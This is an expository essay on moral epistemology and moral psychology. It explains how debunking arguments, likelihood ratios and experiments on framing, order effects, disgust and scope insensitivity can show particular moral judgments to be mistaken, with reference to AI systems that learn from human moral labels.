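# How particular moral judgments are diagnosed as mistaken from their causes and inconsistencies

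## What it means to call a single moral judgment mistaken

Moral judgments are verdicts about what is right, wrong, fair or deserved, and people get some of them wrong. Philosophers and psychologists have developed ways to identify particular mistaken judgments by examining what caused a judgment, the factual beliefs behind it, or how it fits with the same person's other judgments. This is narrower than moral scepticism, the view that nobody has moral knowledge. Someone who finds a local error, meaning a mistake in one moral judgment or a small class of them, can keep trusting the rest, and usually has to.

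Suppose a judge sentencing a sixteen-year-old Black boy for breaking into a shop concludes that he deserves several years in prison. The boy's race made her harsher than she would otherwise have been. She also believes that he carried a knife, when in fact his companion carried it. The month before, she gave probation to a White boy of the same age and record for much the same break-in. If someone had asked her about the difference, she would have pointed to the knife, and she has no other explanation.

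Anyone who wants to work out what is right has to start from judgments like hers, because there is little else to use. We will call any person or machine with this task a learner. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) examines an early machine learner, Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. A human judgment used as training data is called a label. A learner that copies its labels without correcting them will copy the judge's harshness as well as her good sense.

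A model trained on human labels also cannot look up the right answers and throw out the labels that disagree. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) notes that the field has no objective ground truth and that human annotators bring disagreement and cognitive bias. Current models do respond to details that seem irrelevant. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested models from six families on 550 sentences, each written in 26 variants that differed only in details such as pronoun, gender or name. The models' judgments of whether the conduct was fair changed with those details. The experiment does not trace the changes to particular human labels, though human text is the likely source.

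A learner can closely match people's verdicts and still miss their grounds, which it needs in order to tell which verdicts are mistaken. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) compared people and models on 500 moral questions and found that models often agreed with the human majority but gave different grounds, for instance putting more or less weight on harm, desert or promise-keeping.

### False, unjustified, or in conflict

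If a judge concludes that a boy deserves years in prison, her judgment could be mistaken in more than one sense. It could be false, because he does not deserve that sentence. It could be unjustified, because she has no good grounds for it, even if it is true. Or it could conflict with another of her judgments. She cannot consistently hold that this boy deserves prison, that a second boy deserves probation, and that there is no morally relevant difference between them. She must give up at least one of these claims, but the conflict alone does not show which.

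Showing that a judgment is unjustified does not show that it is false, an important difference that people easily overlook. In *Debunking Debunking*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) use a standard distinction from epistemology. A rebutting defeater is information that gives positive reason to think a belief false, while an undercutting defeater only removes the support the belief had. In their example, Carlos believes that Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class, then learns that Alice gives everybody an A. This undercuts Carlos's reason for the belief, but Bob may still be an excellent student. If Carlos had learned that Bob failed all his other classes, he would have had a rebutting defeater.

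A debunking argument, as most philosophers now use the term, supplies an undercutting defeater. It starts from how someone formed a belief and concludes that the belief is unjustified. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that such arguments "do nothing to show that p itself is *false*", where p is the claim believed. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and you discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that produces exactly this belief. You should stop trusting the belief, at least until you have checked, even though Napoleon did lose at Waterloo.

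The right response to a successful debunking argument is to withhold judgment rather than adopt the opposite view, as Kumar and May (2019) stress in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*. If race convinced the judge that the boy deserves prison, she should set the verdict aside and look at the case again, but she may not yet conclude that he deserves probation.

Debunking also has limited reach, because it removes only one support for a belief that may have several. Kahane mentions a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease. Even if they did, Marx gave reasons for his views, and anyone who wants to reject them has to find fault with those reasons. The same is true of our judge if she wrote a careful opinion that is not itself a product of the bias. A belief's origins matter most when only an intuition supports it, which Kahane thinks is often the case in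 ethics.

### How much a judgment counts as evidence

Probability makes the idea of undercutting exact. Let M be a moral claim, say that a certain act was wrong, and let J be the fact that a certain person judges it so. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of M given J = prior odds of M × P(J | M) / P(J | not M)

The prior odds are the learner's odds on M before hearing the judgment. P(J | M) is the probability that this person condemns the act if it is wrong, and P(J | not M) is the probability that she condemns it if it is not wrong. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong her judgment is as evidence for M.

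Suppose she condemns 80% of wrong acts and 20% of innocent ones. Her condemnation then multiplies the odds that an act is wrong by 80/20, or 4. A learner who started at even odds moves to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A learner who thought the act very likely innocent, at odds of 1 to 9, moves to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

Now suppose the learner discovers that her condemnations are produced by something like irritation at the accused person's manner, and that this leads her to condemn 60% of the time whether or not the act was wrong. The ratio is 60/60, or 1, so her judgment is no evidence, and the odds return to where they stood before she gave it. They do not drop below that point, which is why debunking normally shows only that a judgment is unjustified. The learner who started at 1 to 9 will again think the act probably innocent, but because of what he believed beforehand.

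Bourget and Mendelovici use this comparison to define debunking. On their account, a person's justification for a belief is debunked exactly when the person learns that the justification is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if it is false. Their main opponents are explanationists, who hold that a belief loses its standing once we learn that nothing suitably related to its content explains why we have it. Bourget and Mendelovici offer a counterexample in which a random cosmic event fixes in Gabby the belief that ripe Gala apples are red before she has seen one. She later sees plenty of red Gala apples. The apples do not help explain why she holds the belief, but it is obviously justified. On Bourget and Mendelovici's view, a belief's suspect origin matters only so far as it is evidence about the ratio of the two likelihoods.

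Most real influences will not bring the ratio all the way down to 1. Suppose the judge condemns 80% of guilty White defendants and 20% of innocent ones, as before, but 90% of guilty Black defendants and 45% of innocent ones. Her condemnation of a Black defendant then multiplies the odds of guilt by only 2, but a learner who ignored it would still lose information. Her decision not to condemn is stronger evidence when the defendant is Black, because she has let him off in spite of her bias. It lowers the odds of guilt by a factor of 5.5 (10/55), compared with 4 (20/80) for a White defendant.

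The ratio can also fall below 1, in which case the fact that someone made the judgment is evidence against it. Shafer-Landau, in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, allows for something like this. If we know that a belief has a typically distorting kind of origin, as with what people pronounce when dead drunk, we can show that the belief is likely false. But this requires a source that is wrong more often than chance, which is much worse than one with no connection to the truth, and a learner would need to know the source's track record to tell that it was that bad.

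By the same arithmetic, collecting more labels may not help. If ten people each multiply the odds by 4 and their errors are independent, together they multiply the odds by about a million. If all ten respond only to the same irrelevant cause, their labels leave the odds unchanged.

### What goes into a diagnosis

Real figures like 80 and 20 are hard to obtain. A diagnosis is an argument that a particular judgment is mistaken or unsupported, based on its causes, its factual basis or its conflicts. In practice, it combines an empirical finding with a normative premise. To be useful, it must also show in which direction the judgment should be corrected.

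The charge of racial bias requires an empirical finding that race affects verdicts of this kind, and there is decent evidence that it can. In *Race and the Fragility of the Legal Distinction between Juveniles and Adults*, Rattan, Levine and colleagues (2012) prompted people to think of either a Black or a White juvenile offender. Those who thought of a Black offender rated juveniles in general as closer to adults in culpability and gave more support to severe sentences. For mock juries, *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* reports a meta-analysis of 34 studies with 7,397 participants, which found a small but reliable racial bias that was stronger when participants had received no judicial instructions. However, *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* reports that several recent experiments found that mock jurors view racial minorities more favourably than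 White people, perhaps because participants do not want to look racist.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission also found a gap in real sentences. In fiscal years 2017 to 2021, Black males received federal sentences 13.4% longer than White males did. The gap was 4.7% when the Commission left out probation and counted only prison terms. A gap in outcomes does not by itself establish anything about anyone's moral judgment, because it could arise earlier in the process, for example in what prosecutors decide to charge. Nor can an average establish that race influenced this judge in this case, so the evidence as a whole supports only a reasonable suspicion that it did. Kumar and May would count her verdict as unjustified only if race were a main basis for it, not just one influence that shifted it slightly.

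The normative premise is that race by itself makes no difference to how blameworthy someone is. No experiment could establish this. Kumar and May argue that debunkers do not derive an "ought" from an "is", as critics sometimes charge, because their premises include a moral claim from the beginning. They add that the argument works only if this premise is more plausible than the judgment being challenged. The premise about race easily meets this condition. The other complaints against the judge need normative premises too. Her error about the knife bears on what the boy deserves only if carrying a knife would have made him more culpable, and the two sentences she gave conflict only if the boys do not differ in any morally relevant way.

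People most often forget the direction of correction, meaning which judgment should change and towards what. If race explains why the judge treated the two boys differently, she may have been too harsh with the Black boy, but the finding fits equally well with her having been too lenient with the White one. Kumar and May make this point about a well-known study of parole decisions, in which judges granted parole to about 65% of applicants just after a meal and to almost none just before one. The study supports only the claim that judges are too harsh when hungry or too lenient when full, though commentators concluded that hungry judges are too harsh. Kumar and May would not rest even the weaker claim on a single study.

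To get further, the learner needs an independent reason to trust one of the two judgments more than the other. In the case of the two boys, the false belief about the knife provides one, because it affects only the harsh sentence, while the influence of race casts the same doubt on both. If the rest of the case is as described, the learner therefore has a reason to move towards probation.

### Error with and without moral facts

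Calling a moral judgment mistaken may seem to presuppose that there are moral facts. Naturalist moral realism is one family of views that accepts such facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) defines it as the view that moral facts are natural facts, that they do not depend on anyone's beliefs or attitudes, and that broadly scientific methods can investigate them. The stock example is the theory that goodness is pleasure. If that theory were true, whether a particular act was good would be an empirical question. For such a naturalist, a mistaken moral judgment is much like any other mistaken belief about the world.

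Anti-realists deny that there are such independent moral facts, but they also need an account of error, and most have one. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) describes a view on which a person has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she had one after bringing all her evaluative judgments into balance with one another. On that view, she can easily be wrong about a particular reason today. Kahane thinks evolutionary debunking is different, because the complaint that natural selection failed to track moral truth makes sense only if there is an attitude-independent truth to track. Whether or not Kahane is right about that, the judge can be wrong by standards she would accept herself.

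Street and Joyce are known for global debunking, which casts doubt on all of a person's moral or evaluative judgments. Street argues that natural selection has shaped our values so thoroughly that, if realism were true and selection had no connection with moral truth, most of our evaluative judgments would probably be mistaken. She takes this as a reason to give up realism, while Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified. Local debunking challenges only some judgments. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, for example, attack certain intuitions about harm but spare the utilitarian ones. Kahane doubts that an evolutionary argument can be confined to some judgments in this way. Kumar and May think sweeping arguments are weak because a cause general enough to influence most moral beliefs is seldom clearly a bad one, and the clearly bad causes have small effects.

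A local diagnosis always leaves some moral judgments unchallenged, and it also relies on some. The learner must accept the moral claim that race makes no difference to blame before it can discount the judge's verdict. Estimating the likelihood ratio also requires a moral premise, though less obviously, because nobody can say how often she condemns the innocent without some view about who is innocent. Street makes the general point that we can test evaluative judgments only against our other evaluative judgments, together with the non-evaluative facts. But the learner turned to human judgments because it did not yet know what was right, so the normative premise it needs may be part of the knowledge it was supposed to acquire from them.

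## Testing whether a judgment responds to something morally irrelevant

The judge in our example would probably sincerely deny that the boy's race affected his sentence. People often cannot tell what caused their own moral judgments, so asking them for their reasons is not enough. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they compare how people judge two versions of a case that differ in one feature. If the judgments differ, the researchers have found a difference effect.

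To test for racial bias, researchers could give a hundred judges the same case file, change only the boy's race in half of the copies, and hand the copies out at random. This makes the two groups of judges alike on average, so if their sentences differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the files. The files must also differ in nothing else, which is hard to arrange. If the researchers signal race with a name, readers may also make different guesses about the boy's income or neighbourhood, and nobody can then tell which guess changed the sentence.

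A difference effect counts against a judgment only if the feature that produces it is morally irrelevant, because some features ought to change our judgments. Kumar and May note that people condemn intentional harms far more than accidental ones, and nobody treats this as a bias.

### The disease problem

The most famous experiment of this kind is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. Some read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Programs A and C are the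 same, since saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die. Programs B and D are also the same. Yet 72% chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, and only 22% when they read about deaths.

A framing effect is a change in judgment that comes from wording or order while the facts stay the same. Critics have questioned whether the facts do stay the same. When 600 people are at risk, a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. For that reader the two descriptions differ in content, so choosing differently would be reasonable. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, reply that critics must make this objection study by study, and that it does not apply where the descriptions are equivalent.

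The experiment is also limited as evidence about morality, because Tversky and Kahneman asked people which program they would favour, and a person can favour one program without thinking the other wrong. For this reason, Demaree-Cotton leaves the disease problem out of her review of the evidence in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016).

### What group figures show about one person

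Tversky and Kahneman used a between-subjects design, in which each person sees only one version, so nobody is observed changing their mind. The researchers have to infer from the difference between groups how an individual would have responded to the other wording.

The gap of 50 percentage points means that at least 50% of people would have chosen differently under the other wording. The true share could be anywhere up to 94%, because some people might react in the opposite way and choose the sure option only when they read about deaths. Their choices would cancel out other people's in the totals. The share would be 94% if all of the 72% chose the sure option only because they read about lives saved, and all of the 22% chose it only because they read about deaths. Most people who react to the wording presumably react in the same direction, so the share is probably near 50%, but the experiment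 does not establish this.

The risk also differs from person to person. If nobody reacts in the opposite way, everyone who gambled after reading about lives saved would also have gambled after reading about deaths, while about seven in ten of the 72% who chose the sure option (50 out of 72) did so only because of the wording. So a learner should put more trust in a judgment that goes against the frame's influence, just as it should give more weight to the biased judge's decision not to condemn a Black defendant. Demaree-Cotton recognizes this, but she thinks that people outside the laboratory seldom know which frame is influencing them and so should assume the average risk.

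In a within-subjects design, each person judges both versions, so researchers can see who changes their answer. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which hides the effect. They also sometimes give different answers to the same question, so researchers need to repeat some questions unchanged to measure how much of the switching is noise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subjects experiments alone cannot tell us how far framing affects moral judgment. They tested four kinds of framing effect within subjects and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

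Even a within-subjects experiment on the judge herself would show only how often she responds to race in an experiment. The learner would have to assume that she treats real files in much the same way.

### How large framing effects are

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 published experiments on valence framing, in which researchers describe the same outcomes in positive or negative terms. The experiments came from 109 articles and had 49,564 participants. Across the between-subjects experiments, the average effect was d = 0.50, which means the two groups' average answers differed by half a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in one group would stand at about the 69th percentile of the other.

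That figure is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. McDonald and colleagues saw two signs of this bias: small studies with weak results were missing, and suspiciously many results fell right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. They estimated that 93 results were missing, filled them in, and got a corrected effect of d = 0.22, which would put the average person at about the 59th percentile. The correction assumes that an unbiased set of results would be symmetrical around the average, so 0.22 is a rough estimate, though it is still clearly above zero.

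The within-subjects experiments gave d = 0.67. Researchers calculate d differently for such experiments, dividing by the standard deviation of the changes in individual people, so the higher figure does not mean that the effect was larger. Only 19 of the articles used this design.

It is uncertain how far these averages apply to moral judgment in general. When McDonald and colleagues sorted 243 of the between-subjects results by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from versions with a different catastrophe or number of lives, together 85% of the total. The original problem also produced somewhat larger effects than the other scenarios (0.55 against 0.46). The average therefore mostly describes how people respond to one unusual kind of choice.

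### From framing effects to unreliability

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher and one of the authors of the meta-analysis, has used framing effects to attack moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A moral intuition needs support from other beliefs if it arises where such intuitions are unreliable and we ought to know that they are.
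2. Wherever framing can change people's moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing can change them in many kinds of situation.
4. We ought to be aware of this.
5. So in all those situations, a moral intuition is unjustified unless other beliefs support it.

The argument would suit a learner well because it does not require knowing which verdicts are correct. If someone would call an act right under one description and wrong under an equivalent one, at least one of those verdicts is mistaken.

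Demaree-Cotton objects to the second step. She argues that a process that framing can influence might still give the same answer nearly every time, so we need to know how likely the frame is to decide the verdict. She estimates this from the difference between groups. In one experiment, Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron told people about Nick, who lies about a defect to sell his car. They varied whether the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Among people who read about the stranger first, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger. Among those who read about the friend first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order and 78% would not. Across the studies she reviewed, the share who would not change averages about 80%, even though she left out the experiments that found no effect. Sinnott-Armstrong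 had suggested that a 45% chance of error is too high for a belief to count as justified, but she thinks 20% may well be acceptable.

McDonald and colleagues reject this estimate. They say that Demaree-Cotton missed many published studies, and that a difference between two groups is not the probability that the frame decided a given person's judgment. In the disease problem, as we calculated, figures of 88% and 66% are compatible with anything from 22% to 46% of people changing their answer, so at most 78% of answers are stable.

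A second difficulty is that a person who would give the same verdict under both descriptions may be wrong both times. If 20% of people would switch, and people meet the two descriptions equally often, then at least 10% of judgments are wrong, since every switcher is wrong under one description. The true error rate could be much higher. So Demaree-Cotton's 80% is encouraging about the effect of framing, but it does not show that moral intuitions are right 80% of the time.

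Her figures also don't show whether everyone is swayed a fifth of the time or a fifth of people are swayed every time. The difference would matter to a learner, which could discount the susceptible people if it could identify them. Several frames may also act at once. If five independent frames each had a 20% chance of deciding a judgment, about two judgments in three would depend on at least one of them. Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on whether frames combine in this way.

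Kumar and May accept her estimate and add that framing rarely reverses a verdict. In most of the studies that Sinnott-Armstrong cites, they say, the average answer stays on the same side of the scale's midpoint, so people still think an act is wrong but are slightly less sure. When the average does cross the midpoint, it crosses only slightly, which suggests that people had no firm view to begin with. Kumar and May know of no experiment in which wording or order reverses people's condemnation of someone who deliberately poisons a co-worker.

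Averages can hide reversals, however. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, the average might fall from 6 to 5 because everyone became a little less certain, or because one person in five dropped from 6 to 1. Researchers would have to report individual answers to distinguish the two cases. Even so, Kumar and May are probably right about firm judgments. Most of the evidence for framing effects comes from strange and closely balanced dilemmas, so it gives a learner good reason to distrust verdicts on those but little reason to distrust the verdict on the poisoner.

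### Order effects and moral philosophers

Many philosophers have defended their reliance on intuitions by suggesting that experts may not be swayed by wording and order, even if untrained people are. Several researchers have tested this claim.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published the best-known test in 2012. They gave moral dilemmas in different orders to ethicists, other philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Horvath (2022) reports in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* that order affected the ethicists as much as it affected laypeople. In one comparison between a harmful act and a harmful omission, Demaree-Cotton's table shows that 44% of non-academics judged the two morally equivalent in one order and 33% in the other. Among ethicists with PhDs, the figures were 38% and 17%. In a similar comparison, however, the ethicists' answers did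 not change significantly. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made participants stop and reflect before answering, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they already knew the cases or had settled opinions about them were no less affected.

Later studies have mostly had similar results. In 2020, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer asked ethicists and laypeople whether to push a man in front of a train to save several others. One version of the case offered only two options, pushing him or doing nothing, and the other added four more. The order in which people saw the versions significantly affected the ethicists' judgments but not the laypeople's.

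Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe a larger, preregistered experiment on five known biases. In one case, a man can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. In the question, the noise was described either as saving the swimmers or as killing the fisherman. This wording changed the laypeople's answers but did not significantly change the philosophers'. In a version of the disease problem, the wording influenced both groups. Over all five cases, framing had a significant effect on both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but that difference could have been due to chance.

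The experiment also suggests that Demaree-Cotton's average may make moral judgment look less stable than it is. Four of the lower figures in her table come from studies that changed the person in the story from "Jim" or "John" to "you". She doubted that this change was morally irrelevant, since people know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's. Horvath and Wiegmann tested a change of this kind with a large sample and found no significant effect in either group.

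Horvath concludes that intuitive expertise in philosophy is "largely a myth". His plausible explanation is that philosophers seldom find out whether an intuition was correct, let alone whether the order of the examples affected it. Chess players, by contrast, get quick and reliable feedback on thousands of positions, and one study found that grandmasters resist order effects that still influence ordinary masters. Giving ethicists' judgments extra weight might help a learner in other ways, but it is unlikely to eliminate framing effects.

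### Knobe's case for stability

The philosopher Joshua Knobe expected experiments to show that intuitions are unstable, but he now argues that they are stable. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021), he accepts that the order in which people consider cases can affect their judgments, but points out that these effects are narrow. The standard examples are two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the sidetrack case, you can turn it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. People who consider the footbridge case first are more likely to say that turning the trolley is wrong, but considering the sidetrack case first has little or no effect on people's judgments about pushing the man.

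Wiegmann and Waldmann suggest that order matters because the footbridge case forces people to think about the man who dies, and they carry this attention over to the next case. On their account, people can otherwise concentrate on the five in the sidetrack case and pay less attention to the one. If that is right, order should not matter when saving some people and killing another are part of the same chain of events. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested such a case, in which you push three people out of danger but cause someone else's death, and found no order effect.

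This mostly concerns something different from the meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues, despite any apparent conflict. Much of Knobe's evidence comes from experiments in which everyone reads the same text and the researchers change something about the situation, such as the smell of the room. When other teams repeated those experiments, almost none of the effects reappeared. A separate project repeated a range of studies in experimental philosophy, most of which change the text itself, and 90% of the replications succeeded. Reports that wording affects judgments therefore deserve more weight than reports that smells do.

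Knobe also does not infer that intuitions are true because they are stable. In one large international study, 47% of people said that free will is possible in a deterministic universe and 53% said it is not. About half of those answers must be wrong, however stable they are.

### Disgust

For some years, studies of disgust seemed to be the best evidence that irrelevant circumstances shape moral judgment. Researchers reported that people judged others more harshly after smelling a foul spray or drinking something bitter. Psychologists call such disgust incidental because it has nothing to do with the act people are judging.

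In 2015 Landy and Goodwin combined 51 studies of incidental disgust, with 5,102 participants. According to Knobe, they found a small average effect (d = 0.11), which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias (d = -0.01). The most striking results also failed to replicate. The original experiment with the bitter drink had 57 participants and reported a very large effect (d = 1.22), but when a later team repeated it with 1,137 participants, they found a negligible effect in the opposite direction. Another experiment had found that washing one's hands after watching a disgusting film made moral judgments milder (d = -0.85), but the replication found no effect (d = 0.01).

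These failures do not refute every argument for distrusting disgust. The philosopher Kelly's argument in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology* concerns disgust at the very thing a person is judging, such as same-sex marriage or stem cell research. He argues that disgust evolved to protect us from poisons and parasites, and that social groups later began using it to enforce their norms. Oversensitivity is useful when the danger is infection, because eating rotten meat is worse than throwing away good meat. In moral matters, it leads people to worry irrationally about taint and pollution. Disgust also varies widely between cultures and can make it easier to dehumanise others.

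Kelly argues more generally that if a psychological mechanism is problematic in a relevant way, and we can identify the judgments it influences, then we should discount those judgments. In his view, disgust meets both conditions, so it gives no support to any moral judgment. He allows that someone who feels disgusted may still have good reasons for the same judgment.

Experiments with foul smells do not test this argument, because disgust at an act could influence people's judgment of it even if a smell in the room does not. The argument's weak point is the word "problematic", which Kelly admits he cannot define in general. Kumar and May reply that people's disgust adjusts to what they learn, so disgust at cheating, for example, may carry morally relevant information. This makes debunking difficult, because incidental disgust, though clearly irrelevant, has almost no effect on judgment, and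 disgust at the act itself, which may well have an effect, is not clearly irrelevant. *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025) reviews the conflicting findings and offers several ways to reconcile them.

### When an irrelevant cause does no harm

So far we have assumed that if a judgment would have been different without some irrelevant factor, then something went wrong in forming it. Demaree-Cotton made this assumption in 2016 but later rejected it. *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, her short commentary on a book by Joshua May, gives a counterexample.

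Suppose an experimenter makes you angry about something unrelated and then asks you to judge the main character of a story. Your anger makes questions of right and wrong seem important, so you read closely. You notice that someone suffers an injustice, work out who caused it, and conclude that the main character acted wrongly. If the experimenter had made you cheerful instead, you would have daydreamed and answered, without much thought, that he did nothing wrong. Your verdict depends on your mood, which is irrelevant to what he did, but you reached it by considering the right evidence. Your actual reasoning is no worse just because you would have been careless in another mood.

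Demaree-Cotton concludes that a debunker must do more than show that an irrelevant factor changes judgments, even by a large amount. The debunker must also show how the factor changes them, and that people influenced in this way form their judgments badly. Otherwise the same argument would discredit nearly everything we believe, since nearly all of it depends in some way on where we were born, how healthy we are and which problems we happen to have met before.

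Judging by the likelihood ratios, the angry reader's verdict is good evidence and the cheerful reader's is nearly worthless, but a learner that knew only that mood affects verdicts might discount both. The example is imaginary, as Demaree-Cotton says, and anger may not really work this way.

Her defence is also less convincing when an irrelevant factor determines whose faults people look for. Suppose the judge reads every file carefully but searches for aggravating details only when the defendant is Black. The details she finds are real and relevant, and she may reason well about each one. Black defendants will still get longer sentences than White defendants who did the same things. Each harsh sentence might be defensible by itself, and the bias would appear only when comparing her sentences for Black and White defendants.

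Order effects raise a similar question, because thinking about one case may teach a person something that applies to the next. Someone who considers the footbridge case may realise that turning the trolley also kills a person, and so change their mind. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that the principle that order effects make judgments unreliable is ambiguous. On one reading, there is plenty of evidence for the effects, but the principle is false. On the other, the evidence is weak, and the principle would also count against deliberate reasoning, testimony, memory and perception, which are all sensitive to order in the same sense.

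Researchers can partly separate learning from a mere order effect by asking their question after everyone has considered the same cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman came close to this when they asked participants, after the dilemmas, whether killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. In Demaree-Cotton's table, 62% of philosophers agreed if they had seen the side-effect cases first, but only 46% if they had seen the other cases first. Learning can't easily explain this difference, since both groups had seen the same cases by then.

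### The normative premise

An experiment of this kind can therefore show that a feature changes people's judgments and, with more work, how it changes them. To conclude that the judgments are unjustified, we need the normative premise that the feature doesn't affect whether they are true. If Demaree-Cotton is right, we also need the premise that people influenced by the feature in this way are judging badly.

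Almost everyone accepts that wording and order are morally irrelevant, as long as the descriptions convey the same facts. McDonald and colleagues rely on this agreement when they say that psychology can show moral judgments to be unreliable only so far as those judgments respond to factors that both sides of a dispute consider irrelevant. Philosophers disagree about other features, such as whether it matters that someone causes harm with the force of their own muscles. Researchers can also use this method to look for judgments that fail to change when they should, for example when the number of victims rises, but they then need the premise that the feature does matter.

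## Insensitivity to numbers and the preference for identified victims

Almost everyone would agree that a disaster is worse if it kills more people, and that a sick child needs help just as much if we don't know her name. But researchers have reported that people offer about the same amount of money to prevent a small harm as a large one, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. They have also reported an identifiable victim effect, in which people give more to help one particular person than to help anonymous people in similar need. Writers on moral psychology often present both as mistakes that nobody would defend. Before correcting for them, a learner should ask whether people really behave in these ways, and whether the behaviour expresses a mistaken moral judgment.

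### The bird study

The best-known evidence for scope insensitivity comes from a survey about waterfowl. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues told about 1,200 shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls that migrating birds were dying in ponds of waste oil. The government could make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, but this would raise the price of petrol and other goods. The researchers asked the shoppers for the most their household would agree to pay each year for the covers. One group read that the covers would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. After the researchers removed unusable answers, the average amounts were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

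At face value, people were offering four cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third. But individual answers varied widely. Their spread gives a 95% confidence interval of about –$21 to +$37 for the difference between the 2,000-bird and 200,000-bird groups. So people may have been willing to pay as much as 45% more for the larger number, but far less than a hundred times more.

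Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989. It expected the government to base its damage claim on contingent valuation, a method in which researchers ask people to put a price on something they cannot buy. Exxon stood to gain if the method looked unreliable, although Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, writes that the company did not influence the design. The economist Richard Carson, who worked on the opposing study for the state of Alaska, reviewed the wider literature in 1997 and found that most surveys detected some response to the size of the benefit.

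The shoppers may also have had sensible reasons for ignoring the number of birds. In early trials, Desvousges and colleagues noticed that many people were estimating what the netting would cost instead of what the birds were worth to them. They added a sentence to discourage this, but anyone who kept doing it would have given the same answer in all three groups, because the netting costs the same however many birds it saves. People also read in the questionnaire that the deaths amounted to "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of 8.5 million birds. Someone who cares about the survival of the flocks, but not much about individual birds, could reasonably consider all three losses minor.

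A companion survey is harder to explain away. Some shoppers put a price on a plan to reduce the damage from small oil spills, and others put a price on a plan to reduce the damage from both small and large spills. The average was $144 for the smaller plan and $95 for the larger, and statistical tests suggested that the difference was not due to chance alone. Both plans would have prevented 90% of the damage from small spills, and the larger plan would also have prevented 75% of the damage from large ones. People who saw only the larger plan may have averaged the two percentages and found the plan less impressive, though nobody tested this.

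### Why numbers may have little effect

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for scope insensitivity, with different predictions. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people picture a typical case, such as one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and decide what to pay by how the picture makes them feel. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so this explanation predicts that people will offer about the same amount for both.

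Paul Slovic has argued that compassion fades as the number of victims grows. We feel strongly for one person, and each additional victim adds less to the feeling until we become numb. In its strongest form, this explanation predicts that people will give less to a group than to a single person.

The third explanation is that people find it hard to evaluate a number by itself. Few of us know whether 20,000 is a lot of waterfowl to lose in a year. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) points out that a proportion is easier to judge because everyone knows that it runs from 0% to 100%. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) found a similar problem when people considered a charity by itself. They preferred one with low administrative costs, regardless of how many lives it saved per dollar, apparently because those costs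 are easier to evaluate.

If this is the main cause, people should respond to numbers when they can compare two options. Researchers call seeing the options side by side joint evaluation, and seeing only one of them separate evaluation. The shoppers in the bird study made separate evaluations. *Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions worldwide* analyses an online game in which 257,000 people chose between ways of using money, and numbers mattered a great deal. On average, players had a stronger preference for helping at least three strangers than for giving to themselves, and for helping at least six than for giving to a relative. Bekkers (2026), in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions*, cautions that the players chose to take part, that many had come from a website about moral dilemmas, and that nearly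 all the choices were hypothetical. Helping more people also cost the players nothing extra.

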